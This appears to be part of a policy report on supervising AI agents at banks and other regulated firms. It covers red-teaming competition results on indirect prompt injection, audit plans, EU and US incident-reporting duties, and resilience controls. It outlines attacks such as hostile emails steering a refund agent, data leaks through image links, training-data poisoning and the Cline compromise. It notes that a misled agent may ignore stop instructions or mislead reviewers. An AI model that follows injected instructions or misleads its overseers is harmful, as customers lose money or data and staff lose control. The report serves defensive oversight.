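CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later worked with Gray Swan and several AI companies on a much larger test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Every model failed at least once, and the attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

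These percentages depend on what the researchers counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues used all attempts, which is reasonable, but a firm that discarded its exploratory attempts would report a figure four times as high for the same system. A supervisor comparing two firms has to check that both counted the same way.

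Attackers can also achieve many different goals even when few of their attempts succeed. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only one attempt in 200 succeeded. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message to do it with. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper limit for single-message attacks, not a forecast of real attacks.

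After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An auditor who tests a strong model with attacks borrowed from a weak one may therefore find nothing and wrongly approve the system. A better approach is to keep a private collection of attacks that have beaten strong models and replace them as developers learn to block them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the agency will use data from the competition to improve its own tests.

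Successful attacks did not always work a second time, even on the same model. If an attack works half the time, five attempts in a row will all fail about 3% of the time. So an inspector who tries a reported attack once and sees it fail has not shown that the report was wrong. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) similarly notes that success rates can change from one session to the next, and recommends repeated runs. It adds that the attacks used to test a banking chatbot should concern banking. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still pay a fraudulent refund claim.

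### Live tests in finance and file reviews at the FDA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how. A red team then imitates those attackers for at least 12 weeks against live systems that support critical or important functions. Only a few people at the firm know about the test. The authority approves the scope beforehand, and afterwards the firm must plan how to fix the weaknesses.

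The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the security of medical devices mainly by reviewing documents from the manufacturer. Before a company can sell a medical device that connects to the internet, it must send the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities discovered after the sale and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's guidance also recommends including a threat analysis and test reports, including penetration tests. Reviewers can ask for more evidence or refuse to authorise the device, but they don't normally attack it themselves.

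A threat-led test would have a good chance of finding a problem like Cline's shared cache, because the red team looks for any route to its goal. A file review would find it only if the company had thought of it. However, the FDA's method covers every new device of this kind before patients depend on it, while live tests cover only selected firms and the routes the team has time to try. A three-year cycle is also slow for AI, since a developer that replaces its model every two months would have only one version in 18 tested.

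Either kind of check can miss AI-specific weaknesses. A list of components would include a downloaded model but would not show that someone had poisoned it. A red team might leave the refund agent untested because stealing an employee's password was easier than deceiving the agent. An authority can prevent this by requiring the test scenarios to include an attack through the AI system. Even then, DORA's test would cover the refund agent only if the agent supported a critical or important function.

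US bank examiners work somewhere between these two models. According to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), they follow detailed work programmes, rate each bank's information technology, and adapt their checks to the bank's size and risks. The agency supervises about 1,000 institutions, from small community banks to global ones, so it could hardly run a 12-week attack on each. AI supervisors could sensibly do something similar, reviewing files at all firms, testing controls at many, and running live tests at those where a successful attack would do the most harm.

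### When an update voids an audit

An update to an AI system can make earlier test results out of date, even if it does not make the system less secure. This applies to changes in settings as well as to new models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that when Cisco researchers attacked Grok 4.1 Fast over several messages, their success rate was 88.3% with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. If a bank's system were audited with reasoning on and the bank later switched it off to save money, the audit would be a poor guide to the system's security.

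A model that resists attack in one use may not resist it in another. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, although attacks often succeeded when the same model operated a screen. The auditor's conclusion should therefore apply to a complete configuration. The draft prEN 18282 defines a configuration as the parameters, standing instructions and other settings that influence a model's behaviour. For an agent, the auditor should also include its tools and the sources of text it can read.

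For the refund agent, different changes call for different checks:

- After a new model version, more fine-tuning or a change of reasoning mode, the bank should repeat the adversarial tests, including new attacks.
- After adding a tool or raising a spending limit, it should test the controls on that tool and every attack goal that the tool makes possible.
- After adding a source of text, such as customers' emails, it should test indirect prompt injection through that source.

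Evidence about ordinary controls stays valid longer. If the payment software enforces the €50 cap, the bank can still rely on its test of that cap after replacing the model, but it has to repeat the test after every update if the cap is only a sentence in the model's instructions.

Replaying the old attacks on the new version is an easy first check, but it detects only large changes. The bank would need about 2,300 attempts on each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 2%. A hosted model may also change without the bank's knowledge, so the contract should require the provider either to keep the same version or to give notice of changes.

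The FDA has a partial solution for AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can describe the changes it expects to make and the tests it will run for each. If the FDA authorises this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A bank and its supervisor could agree on a similar plan, as long as it also specified which test results would stop an update.

### What a firm can show for a model it did not build

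A firm that builds a system on another company's model depends on that company for much of its evidence. Punzi and colleagues, who studied this problem with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, point out that even open models can be opaque, since a firm can have all the weights and still be unable to explain how they produce a result.

A bank in this position can still provide evidence of why it chose the model, which version it runs, what the agent can do, and how the complete agent performed under attack. It cannot show that nobody poisoned the original training data. A bank that only deploys a finished agent knows even less, but it can still test the agent through its ordinary interface and keep the logs.

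The developer's own test results are useful but do not replace tests of the bank's agent. In Anthropic's July 2026 measurements of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks put the three in the opposite order, with average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Both sets of results may be accurate, since the companies used different attacks and tasks, but a bank that used one set to choose the safest model would have picked the one that did worst in the other.

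If the bank cannot get the information it needs, its supervisor may be able to. Before the July 2026 amendments, *Article 75, EU AI Act* allowed an authority investigating a high-risk system to ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model that it could not get itself. The Office had 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant. In the United States, the OCC can examine certain services that other companies provide to banks, so its examiners need not always rely on what the bank knows about its supplier.

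### An inspection plan for the bank's agent

The following plan would suit a financial supervisor with a small team of testers. They would work on a copy of the agent with invented customers, except when testing the bank's alarms, which requires the live system and test accounts. No EU rule sets the thresholds in the last column, so the supervisor should agree on them with the bank before the tests begin.

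| Question | Evidence to request | Test | Finding that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a misled agent do? | List of tools, permissions, spending limits and storage shared with other systems | Send requests straight to the payment software for €51, for repeated €50 refunds and for another customer's account | The software accepts a request that breaks the bank's limits |
| Whose text can reach the model? | List of every source, including emails, uploads and payment descriptions | Plant a harmless instruction in each source | The agent follows a stranger's instruction, or the testers find a source missing from the list |
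| Can data leave the bank? | List of web addresses that the agent and the customer's browser can contact | Try to make the agent put an invented balance in an image link | The balance reaches an outside server |
| How often do attacks succeed? | Full results for each goal, with the number of distinct attacks and all failed attempts | Run 300 different attacks for each serious goal, then give skilled testers 100 adaptive attempts at each | Any attack leaks another customer's data or causes a loss above the agreed limit |
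| Can someone poison the fine-tuning data? | Names of people who can add records, and a log of changes | Add a batch of marked false records to a copy of the data | The bank's checks accept the batch |
| Do the old test results still apply? | Model version, settings and tools at the last test and today | Compare the two lists and replay the earlier attacks | The bank made an important change without testing again |
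| What does the bank know about the model? | The developer's test results, known weaknesses and promises to give notice of changes | Check whether those results cover the version and type of use that the bank chose | The bank relied on results for a different version or use and ran no tests of its own |
| Would the bank notice an attack? | Alarm rules, and logs of prompts, retrieved documents and tool requests | Attack test accounts on the live system without warning the staff who monitor it | Nobody notices within a day, or the logs do not show how the attack worked |

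## When an attack on an AI system must be reported

Supervisors inspect firms only occasionally, so they learn about most attacks from the firms themselves. EU law requires firms to report some attacks, but the duties are spread over several laws with different triggers and deadlines. For example, a bank may have to report a leak to its financial supervisor within hours but not have to report it under the AI Act.

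### From event to serious incident

Each law attaches its reporting duty to a particular kind of problem. An email with hidden instructions for the bank's refund agent could involve all of these:

- An event is anything observable that happens in a system, such as the arrival of the email in the document store.
- A vulnerability is a weakness, here the agent's tendency to obey text in emails. It exists even if nobody ever sends such an email.
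- A near miss is an event that could have compromised data or services but did not. For example, the agent obeys the email and writes a link containing a customer's balance, but the browser refuses to open it.
- A cybersecurity incident is an event that does compromise data or services, for example when the balance reaches the attacker.
- A serious incident, under the AI Act, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of four listed harms.

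The definitions of near miss and incident follow NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors such as energy and health. The two can be hard to tell apart. When the browser blocks the link, no data has escaped, but the attacker has already changed the agent's answer, so the bank could classify the attack as either a near miss or an incident.

According to the Act's text in AGORA, the four harms are:

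1. death or serious harm to a person's health
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not require an attacker. If a patient dies because a training error led a triage system to misjudge their chest pain, that is a serious incident but not a cybersecurity incident. If someone steals the bank's standing instructions and does nothing with them, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a serious incident under the Act.

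The harm can also be indirect, as the law firm Jones Walker notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidance. In the triage example, the system causes harm only because a nurse relies on its ranking. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, criticises key terms in the definition as vague or undefined. For instance, the Act doesn't specify the amount at which a financial loss becomes "serious harm to property".

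### The deadlines in Article 73

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must do so immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left the final deadlines unchanged:

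- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of people's rights that affects several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

If the provider does not yet know enough, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system caused it.

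The time limit can start before the provider knows about the incident, because it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose a hospital realises on 1 March that a triage system it bought has seriously harmed a patient, but tells the provider only on 12 March. The 15 days end on 16 March, so the provider has four days left. The Act requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

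After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This can conflict with the need to stop an attack quickly. A bank can reduce the conflict by saving the model version, its settings, the document store and the logs before repairing anything. It may need the developer's help to do so with a hosted model.

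The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to the Office instead, which must pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system harms somebody in Portugal, the amended article requires the Office to tell the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Portuguese one.

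It is not entirely clear when Article 73 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the date as 2 August 2026, but the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amended Act postpones the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The most sensible reading is that providers need not report until the high-risk rules apply to their systems. Older systems that are exempt from the Act until their design changes would then also be exempt from reporting.

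### The narrower duty and the draft guidance

Some providers of systems listed in Annex III, such as credit-scoring systems, already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Under Article 73(9), these providers report only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to Taylor Wessing, the draft guidance treats the reporting duties in NIS2 and in DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, as equivalent. Medical devices have a similar exception.

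Suppose an attacker poisons a bank's scoring model so that it approves loans to fraudsters, and the bank loses €2 million. The AI Act does not require the bank to report this, even if the loss is serious harm to property. The Act would require a report if the poisoned model instead rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin.

The exception spares banks from describing the same attack twice. Little information is lost nationally, because the financial supervisor normally receives both kinds of report. The Commission, which receives AI Act reports from every country, may lose more, and its figures could undercount attacks on banks' AI systems because the banks reported them under DORA.

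Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The 2025 draft still appears to be the latest version, so the 24-hour limit for deployers and the list of equivalent laws could change.

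### Poisoning and theft without a listed harm

A bank might discover 300 false records from a dishonest loan broker two days before it starts using its retrained scoring model. The bank deletes them, and no applicant is affected. Article 73 does not require a report, because none of the four harms has occurred. Other banks that buy records from the same broker may never hear of the attack.

If the poisoned model is already in use, Article 20 of the AI Act may apply. It requires a provider to inform the authority immediately when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no harm has happened yet. However, the provider decides whether there is such a risk, and a bank that removes a backdoor quickly may conclude that the risk no longer exists.

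Theft fits Article 73 even less well, because copying a model's weights doesn't harm anyone's health or disrupt infrastructure. A lawyer could argue that the theft is serious harm to property, although the owner still has the original file.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of this gap for the most capable general models. Article 55 of the Act requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

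Two American states have also introduced reporting duties for developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer in a way that substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if no harm results. New York's RAISE Act has a similar aim but a shorter reporting deadline.

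### The reporting laws compared

CENTR (2026), an association of the organisations that run Europe's national internet domains, describes three steps for reporting under NIS2: a warning, a notification and a full report. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar sequence for makers of hardware and software. They have had to report since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the act's other duties apply.

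| Law or code | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | At most 2, 10 or 15 days |
| NIS2 | Organisations in critical sectors | Significant incidents | National cyber response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, full report a month later |
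| DORA | Financial firms | Major technology incidents | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; update in another 72 hours; final report a month later |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority, where feasible |
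| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Vulnerabilities under active attack, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or a month after the details for an incident |
| Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general models | Serious incidents and serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
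| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, to a suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | Office within the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

The deadline for a report depends partly on its purpose. A cyber response team that hears of an attack within a day can still warn other organisations. A product supervisor who receives a report after 15 days can investigate the cause, but by then the attacker may have attacked other firms.

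### An injected email, hour by hour

Suppose a hostile email has caused the bank's refund agent to leak customers' names and balances through image links. On Monday at 09:00, the bank's staff confirm that the data of 3,000 customers in two EU countries has reached an outside server. This is hour zero, because these deadlines start only when the bank becomes aware of the leak, even if the attacker sent the email weeks earlier.

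The bank first has to decide whether the incident is major under DORA. An incident is major if it involves malicious, unauthorised access to a critical or supervised service and that access may lead to data losses. Whether prompt injection counts as such access is debatable, because the attacker never logged in and the agent sent the data out itself. The bank can avoid the question, because an incident that affects such a service is also major if it meets two of several other thresholds. This leak probably meets the thresholds for data losses and for impact in at least two member states.

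If the bank reaches that conclusion at 15:00, its timetable is as follows:

| Time | Hour | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 0 | The bank becomes aware of the leak |
| Monday 15:00 | 6 | The bank classifies the incident as major |
| Monday 19:00 | 10 | First DORA notification |
| Tuesday 09:00 | 24 | Cyber Resilience Act warning, if that act applies |
| Thursday 09:00 | 72 | GDPR notification, and details under the Cyber Resilience Act if it applies |
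| Thursday 19:00 | 82 | DORA update, if the bank sent the first notification at hour 10 |
| A month after the update | | Final DORA report |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products on the market, so it is unclear whether it applies here. It probably does not if customers reach the agent through the bank's website. If the agent is part of an app that the bank distributes, the app could count as a product, along with the remote computing it needs to work. In that case, if the bank had a fix ready on Wednesday, its final report under the act would be due 14 days later.

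Banks do not file a separate report under NIS2, because DORA applies to them instead. An electricity company with the same leak would follow NIS2. If the incident was significant, the company would send a warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours.

The AI Act does not require the bank to report this leak, because the agent is not a high-risk system. If the agent also did credit scoring, it would be high-risk, and from December 2027 the bank would have to consider Article 73. Under the narrower duty, the bank would have to report only incidents that infringe fundamental rights. These include data protection, so a leak caused by inadequate security could qualify, and the bank would have 15 days to report it. If the same failure harmed customers in at least three member states, it could be a widespread infringement, and the report would be due within 48 hours.

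The model's developer would probably not have to report anything under the Code of Practice, because nobody stole or broke into the model. The American laws would not require a report either, since a leak of bank balances is not a critical safety incident.

The bank must also tell the customers without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk. A criminal who knows someone's name and exact balance can write a convincing message in the bank's name, so the bank would struggle to justify waiting for the final report.

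These deadlines can reward poor monitoring. A bank that keeps detailed logs may discover the leak on the first day and have to notify its supervisor that evening, while a bank without such logs may not discover it for months, and its deadlines start only then. A supervisor should therefore ask when the attack began as well as when the firm noticed it, and treat a long gap as a finding about the firm's monitoring.

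#### If the data is not personal

If the agent leaks the bank's confidential refund rules instead of customers' balances, the GDPR deadline no longer applies. The bank would have no reason to notify the data protection authority, even though fraudsters could use the rules to write more convincing false claims. The DORA deadline still applies if the incident is major, which now depends on how much the leak affects the bank.

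#### If nothing leaks

If the agent writes the image link but the browser blocks it, the bank has no personal data breach to report, and probably no major incident under DORA. It can still voluntarily notify its financial supervisor of a significant cyber threat. Under NIS2, organisations can likewise report near misses voluntarily.

The Cyber Resilience Act could still require a report if the bank's app is a product. The duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability, and the agent followed the attacker's instruction. The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw", which fits a model's tendency to follow instructions from strangers quite well. A failed theft might therefore have to be reported under the Cyber Resilience Act even though the AI Act doesn't require a report.

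#### If the fault is in the supplier's model

Suppose the developer replaced the hosted model on Sunday, and the new version follows instructions that the old one did not. The bank still has to file its DORA and GDPR reports, because outsourcing does not transfer those duties. If the developer handles the personal data on the bank's behalf and discovers the leak first, it must tell the bank without undue delay. The developer does not have to file the bank's DORA report.

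The same model version may also power the agents of 50 other banks. Each bank's leak might be too small to meet DORA's reporting thresholds, so no bank would have to report even if the leaks added up to a large one. If several banks do report, their supervisors can spot the pattern only if the reports name the model and its version. The AI Office supervises the developer, but Article 73 gives it no automatic right to reports about the banks' agents.

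### Should firms report near misses and vulnerabilities?

The attack on Cline, the AI coding tool, shows how early reports could help. Adnan Khan first warned the company 47 days before someone published the altered version of the tool. If a supervisor or cyber response team had also received that warning, it would have had that time to press the company to act.

Reports of near misses are also useful because successful attacks are a small and biased sample. If a spending cap stops an attack at one bank, another bank without a cap may soon lose money to the same attack. A register of harms would omit EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

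The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act leave a gap in responsibility for AI vulnerabilities. In its 2026 action plan, the European Commission asks member states to update their vulnerability disclosure policies because AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster. For poisoning and prompt injection, the plan refers to the AI Act, but Article 73 of that act covers only vulnerabilities that have already led to harm. The Cyber Resilience Act covers vulnerabilities under active attack, but only in products, which leaves out many hosted models.

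#### The problem of overload

A duty to report every attempted attack would produce far too many reports. If 1,000 firms each faced 1,000 attempts a month, they would send a million reports. If each report took ten minutes to read, an authority would need about 1,040 full-time staff to read them all. If firms reported only the 2% of attempts that fooled the model, the number would fall to 20,000, which about 21 people could read. Monthly summaries would reduce the work further.

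More reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. The Commission's plan notes that AI already finds software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If an authority collected thousands of AI vulnerabilities without the staff to follow them up, the main result would be a list that attackers would want to steal.

#### Weak evidence about causes

Firms often cannot tell what caused an AI system's mistake. An attack that works only some of the time may fail when investigators replay it. A sudden rise in rejected loans could come from poisoned records, a change in the economy or an error in a spreadsheet. Even after months of public scrutiny, accounts of the Cline case differ on whether the attacker gained access through prompt injection.

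This justifies asking firms how certain they are about the cause, but not excusing them from reporting. Article 73 already requires a report when there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused the harm. Firms could label the cause as confirmed, probable or possible, and the authority could count each group separately. Firms may also be more candid if a report is not treated as an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Commission's template for the most capable general models, it is not, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

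#### The danger of spreading working attacks

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually keeps it secret until the company has a patch, then publishes the details. This works less well for a model, because a complete patch may never exist. Publishing the details can also help people attack other companies' products, since attacks that work on one strong model often work on others, as they did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied.

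The Cline case supports both sides of this argument. Khan's publication made the company act at once, after more than five weeks of private messages had failed. But the altered version of Cline appeared eight days later, and the attacker may well have read what Khan published.

Firms can report a vulnerability without making it public. An authority could receive the full attack in confidence, check it, and warn other firms about the affected configuration and the available safeguards without publishing the hostile text. This approach depends on the authority's own security, since a collection of attacks that still work would be extremely useful to a criminal.

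On balance, a limited duty is better than a duty to report everything or the present reliance on voluntary reports. Firms should have to report a near miss if an attacker got the model to follow malicious instructions and only the last safeguard prevented serious harm. They should also have to report poisoning in a model already in use, and theft of weights that would help someone attack other deployers. Other unsuccessful attempts could stay in the firm's logs, where an inspector can look at them.

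### What an AI incident report needs

A standard cyber incident form has fields for when the attack began, which machines and services it affected, and what malicious software the attacker used. A firm hit by an attack like EchoLeak could complete the form accurately and still leave out nearly everything that mattered, because the attack used no malicious software and the affected machines all worked normally.

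The Commission's draft template for high-risk systems largely follows existing forms for cyber and medical incidents, with an added question about fundamental rights, according to the training company AI CERTs. For an attack on an AI system, a useful report would also contain:

- the model's exact version and supplier, its settings and its standing instructions
- the text that the model received, with the source of each email, document or web page
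- the tool requests that the model made, including any that other software blocked
- the safeguards that were switched on, and which of them failed or stopped the attack
- the number of times investigators repeated the attack, and how often it worked
- for poisoning, the affected data, who could add to it, and every model trained on it
- the suspected cause, and how certain the firm is about it

For the card-fee leak, the second item would lead the supervisor to the attacker's email, and the third would show which accounts the agent had looked up.

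Most firms could not collect all this within four hours, so the first notification should name the model and describe the suspected route, and the firm can add the rest in later reports. Full conversation logs contain customers' personal data, so the firm should usually keep them secure and provide them when the authority asks, instead of attaching them to every form. The firm may also need the developer's logs, which is a good reason to include access to them in the contract.

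### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would "report once, share many", in the words of Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. The proposal covers NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the laws on critical organisations and electronic identification, but not the AI Act.

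The industry association DIGITALEUROPE wants the portal to cover the AI Act too. Its *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) also asks for one template and consistent deadlines. Those requests matter more than the portal itself. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that, for NIS2, the proposal changes how firms submit reports but not the definition of a significant incident. With the refund agent's leak, a shared portal alone would save the bank from using two websites, but staff would still have to work out which laws applied and when each report was due. Financial firms have similar doubts, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*.

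CENTR opposes a single EU portal. It argues that most European companies already report to only one member state under these laws, so a single portal would mainly benefit companies from outside the EU. It also warns that the portal would attract attackers and that a simple configuration error could disrupt reporting across the EU. The security argument is especially strong for AI incidents, because the portal could hold working attacks that exploit flaws nobody can fully fix. But separate national portals would give attackers 27 targets, and some countries will protect theirs better than others.

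The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The member states want national entry points and an EU-level information point instead of the ENISA portal, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Their text also includes provisions for more uniform notification and for cross-border incidents, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

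The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two institutions can negotiate. In July it seemed inclined to keep the EU-level portal, according to CENTR. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because of a dispute within the EPP, the Parliament's largest group. For now, a bank whose agent leaks customer data must report the leak separately under each law. Even if the institutions agreed on the current proposal, AI Act reports would remain outside the shared system.

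## Resilience requirements for AI deployments

Supervisors learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong, but the harm an attack does depends largely on how well the firm prepared for it. Operational resilience, the ability to keep essential services running through a disruption and to recover from it, reduces the damage from attacks that prevention fails to stop.

Suppose fraudsters find a message that makes the bank's agent approve any claim, and they collect 30 refunds of €50 an hour. If the bank takes three days to notice, it loses:

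30 × €50 × 72 hours = €108,000

A filter that stopped half of the false claims would reduce the loss to €54,000. Switching the agent off within two hours would reduce it to €3,000, even if the filter stopped nothing.

### When there is no patch to wait for

For an ordinary software flaw, resilience mostly has to cover the time until a patch arrives. Suppose a flaw gives attackers a 5% chance of getting in each month. If the bank installs a patch after two weeks, the chance that somebody has already got in is about 2.5%. Prompt injection has no such patch, so the bank is exposed for as long as it runs the agent. Over three years, the same 5% a month adds up to:

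1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

The bank should therefore plan for a successful attack as a probable event. A supervisor can ask what the bank would have lost by this evening if the model had started following an attacker's instructions this morning. The bank's answer should describe those losses, not just the filters meant to prevent them.

Resilient systems still need prevention. The bank can repay stolen money and rebuild a model, but it cannot take back records of customers' balances once an attacker has copied them. Only measures that work before the data leaves are useful against leaks.

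### Containing a misled agent

The most reliable way to contain an agent is to give it few permissions. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are the three EU agencies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets. Their joint statement of July 2026, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, suggests starting with least-privilege access, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. A more advanced version is just-in-time access, which would let a refund agent open a customer's account only while it was working on that customer's complaint.

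*Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper by Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, recommends checking whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. A thousand refunds of €50 may each be within the rules even though nobody at the bank intended to pay out €50,000, so the bank also needs a limit on the total. If honest refunds come to €16,000 a day, spread evenly, and the bank sets a daily limit of €20,000, the fraud described above would reach the limit after about nine hours. A supervisor should check that the limit counts payments by every copy of the agent, because a busy service may run hundreds of copies at once.

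Human approval is best kept for actions that the bank cannot undo, such as making instant payments to outside accounts, deleting records or sending data to another company. The bank can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding each refund for a few hours so that staff have time to cancel a suspicious batch. Most customers will hardly notice the delay.

An employee who approves hundreds of correct requests a day may stop reading them. *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026) quotes a November 2026 statement by the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority that human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". A supervisor can test this by having a bank mix 20 invented false claims into a week's requests and count how many the staff reject. The staff's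 screen should show the amount, the account and the original complaint straight from the bank's records, because a misled AI agent can mislead an employee who sees only its summary.

The off switch has to work outside the model, because an instruction to stop is just more input text and the model may not follow it. The payment software can instead refuse all further requests from the agent. The bank also needs to cancel every key and password that the agent could use. When Cline shut down its agent, it missed one token, which an attacker later used.

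Staff will be less reluctant to act on an early suspicion if they can turn off some of an AI agent's functions separately. A bank, for example, could turn off refunds but leave the agent answering questions about fees. A supervisor can test a switch by asking the bank to use it on a Saturday night and measuring the time until the agent's last tool request. The drill would also show whether the employee on duty has the authority to use the switch.

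Kill switches are harder to design where stopping is dangerous. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank has been exploring them for AI in trading. A trading agent that stops halfway through a series of linked trades could leave a firm with a large unintended position. Even stopping the refund agent may leave some customers without a refund it had promised, so staff need a list of unfinished cases.

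### Keeping the service running

Once the agent is off, someone or something else has to do its work. Suppose it handles 2,000 refund requests a day, and an employee needs eight minutes for each:

2,000 × 8 minutes ≈ 267 hours, or about 33 employees working eight hours each

If the bank has kept only ten people who know the work, they can handle 600 requests a day, and the backlog grows by 1,400 a day. The bank could also write a simple program that pays claims below €20 if the account shows the fee and the customer has had no other refund that year. The program is less helpful than the agent, but nobody can persuade it to break these rules. If it handles four-fifths of the requests, staff are left with 400 a day, which they can manage.

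A second AI model is a convenient fallback if the supplier's server fails, but a poor one during an ongoing attack because it may have the same weakness. Attacks that beat one strong model often work on others.

A firm's impact tolerance is what regulators call the greatest disruption it is prepared to accept. Firms often express it as a length of time, but the most mature UK firms also consider the value and volume of what a cyberattack affects, according to Regulation Tomorrow's (2025) summary of practices that the three UK authorities published in October 2025. Measuring value and volume suits AI agents well, because a hijacked agent can do a lot of harm without interrupting service. The bank might decide that it can tolerate two days without automatic refunds, but no more than €20,000 in false payments and no leak of another customer's balance.

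DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, already requires firms to have continuity and recovery plans and to test them at least once a year. A supervisor could ask the bank to switch the agent off for a full working day during the next test. If the plan depends on 33 trained employees and the bank no longer employs them, it would fail within hours.

### Returning to a known clean model

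Restoring an earlier version is quick, but it helps only if that version covers whatever the attacker changed. If a hostile email is in the document store, an older model will read the same email and may follow its instructions. The bank therefore has to save the whole configuration, including standing instructions, settings, tools, documents and any notes the agent keeps between conversations.

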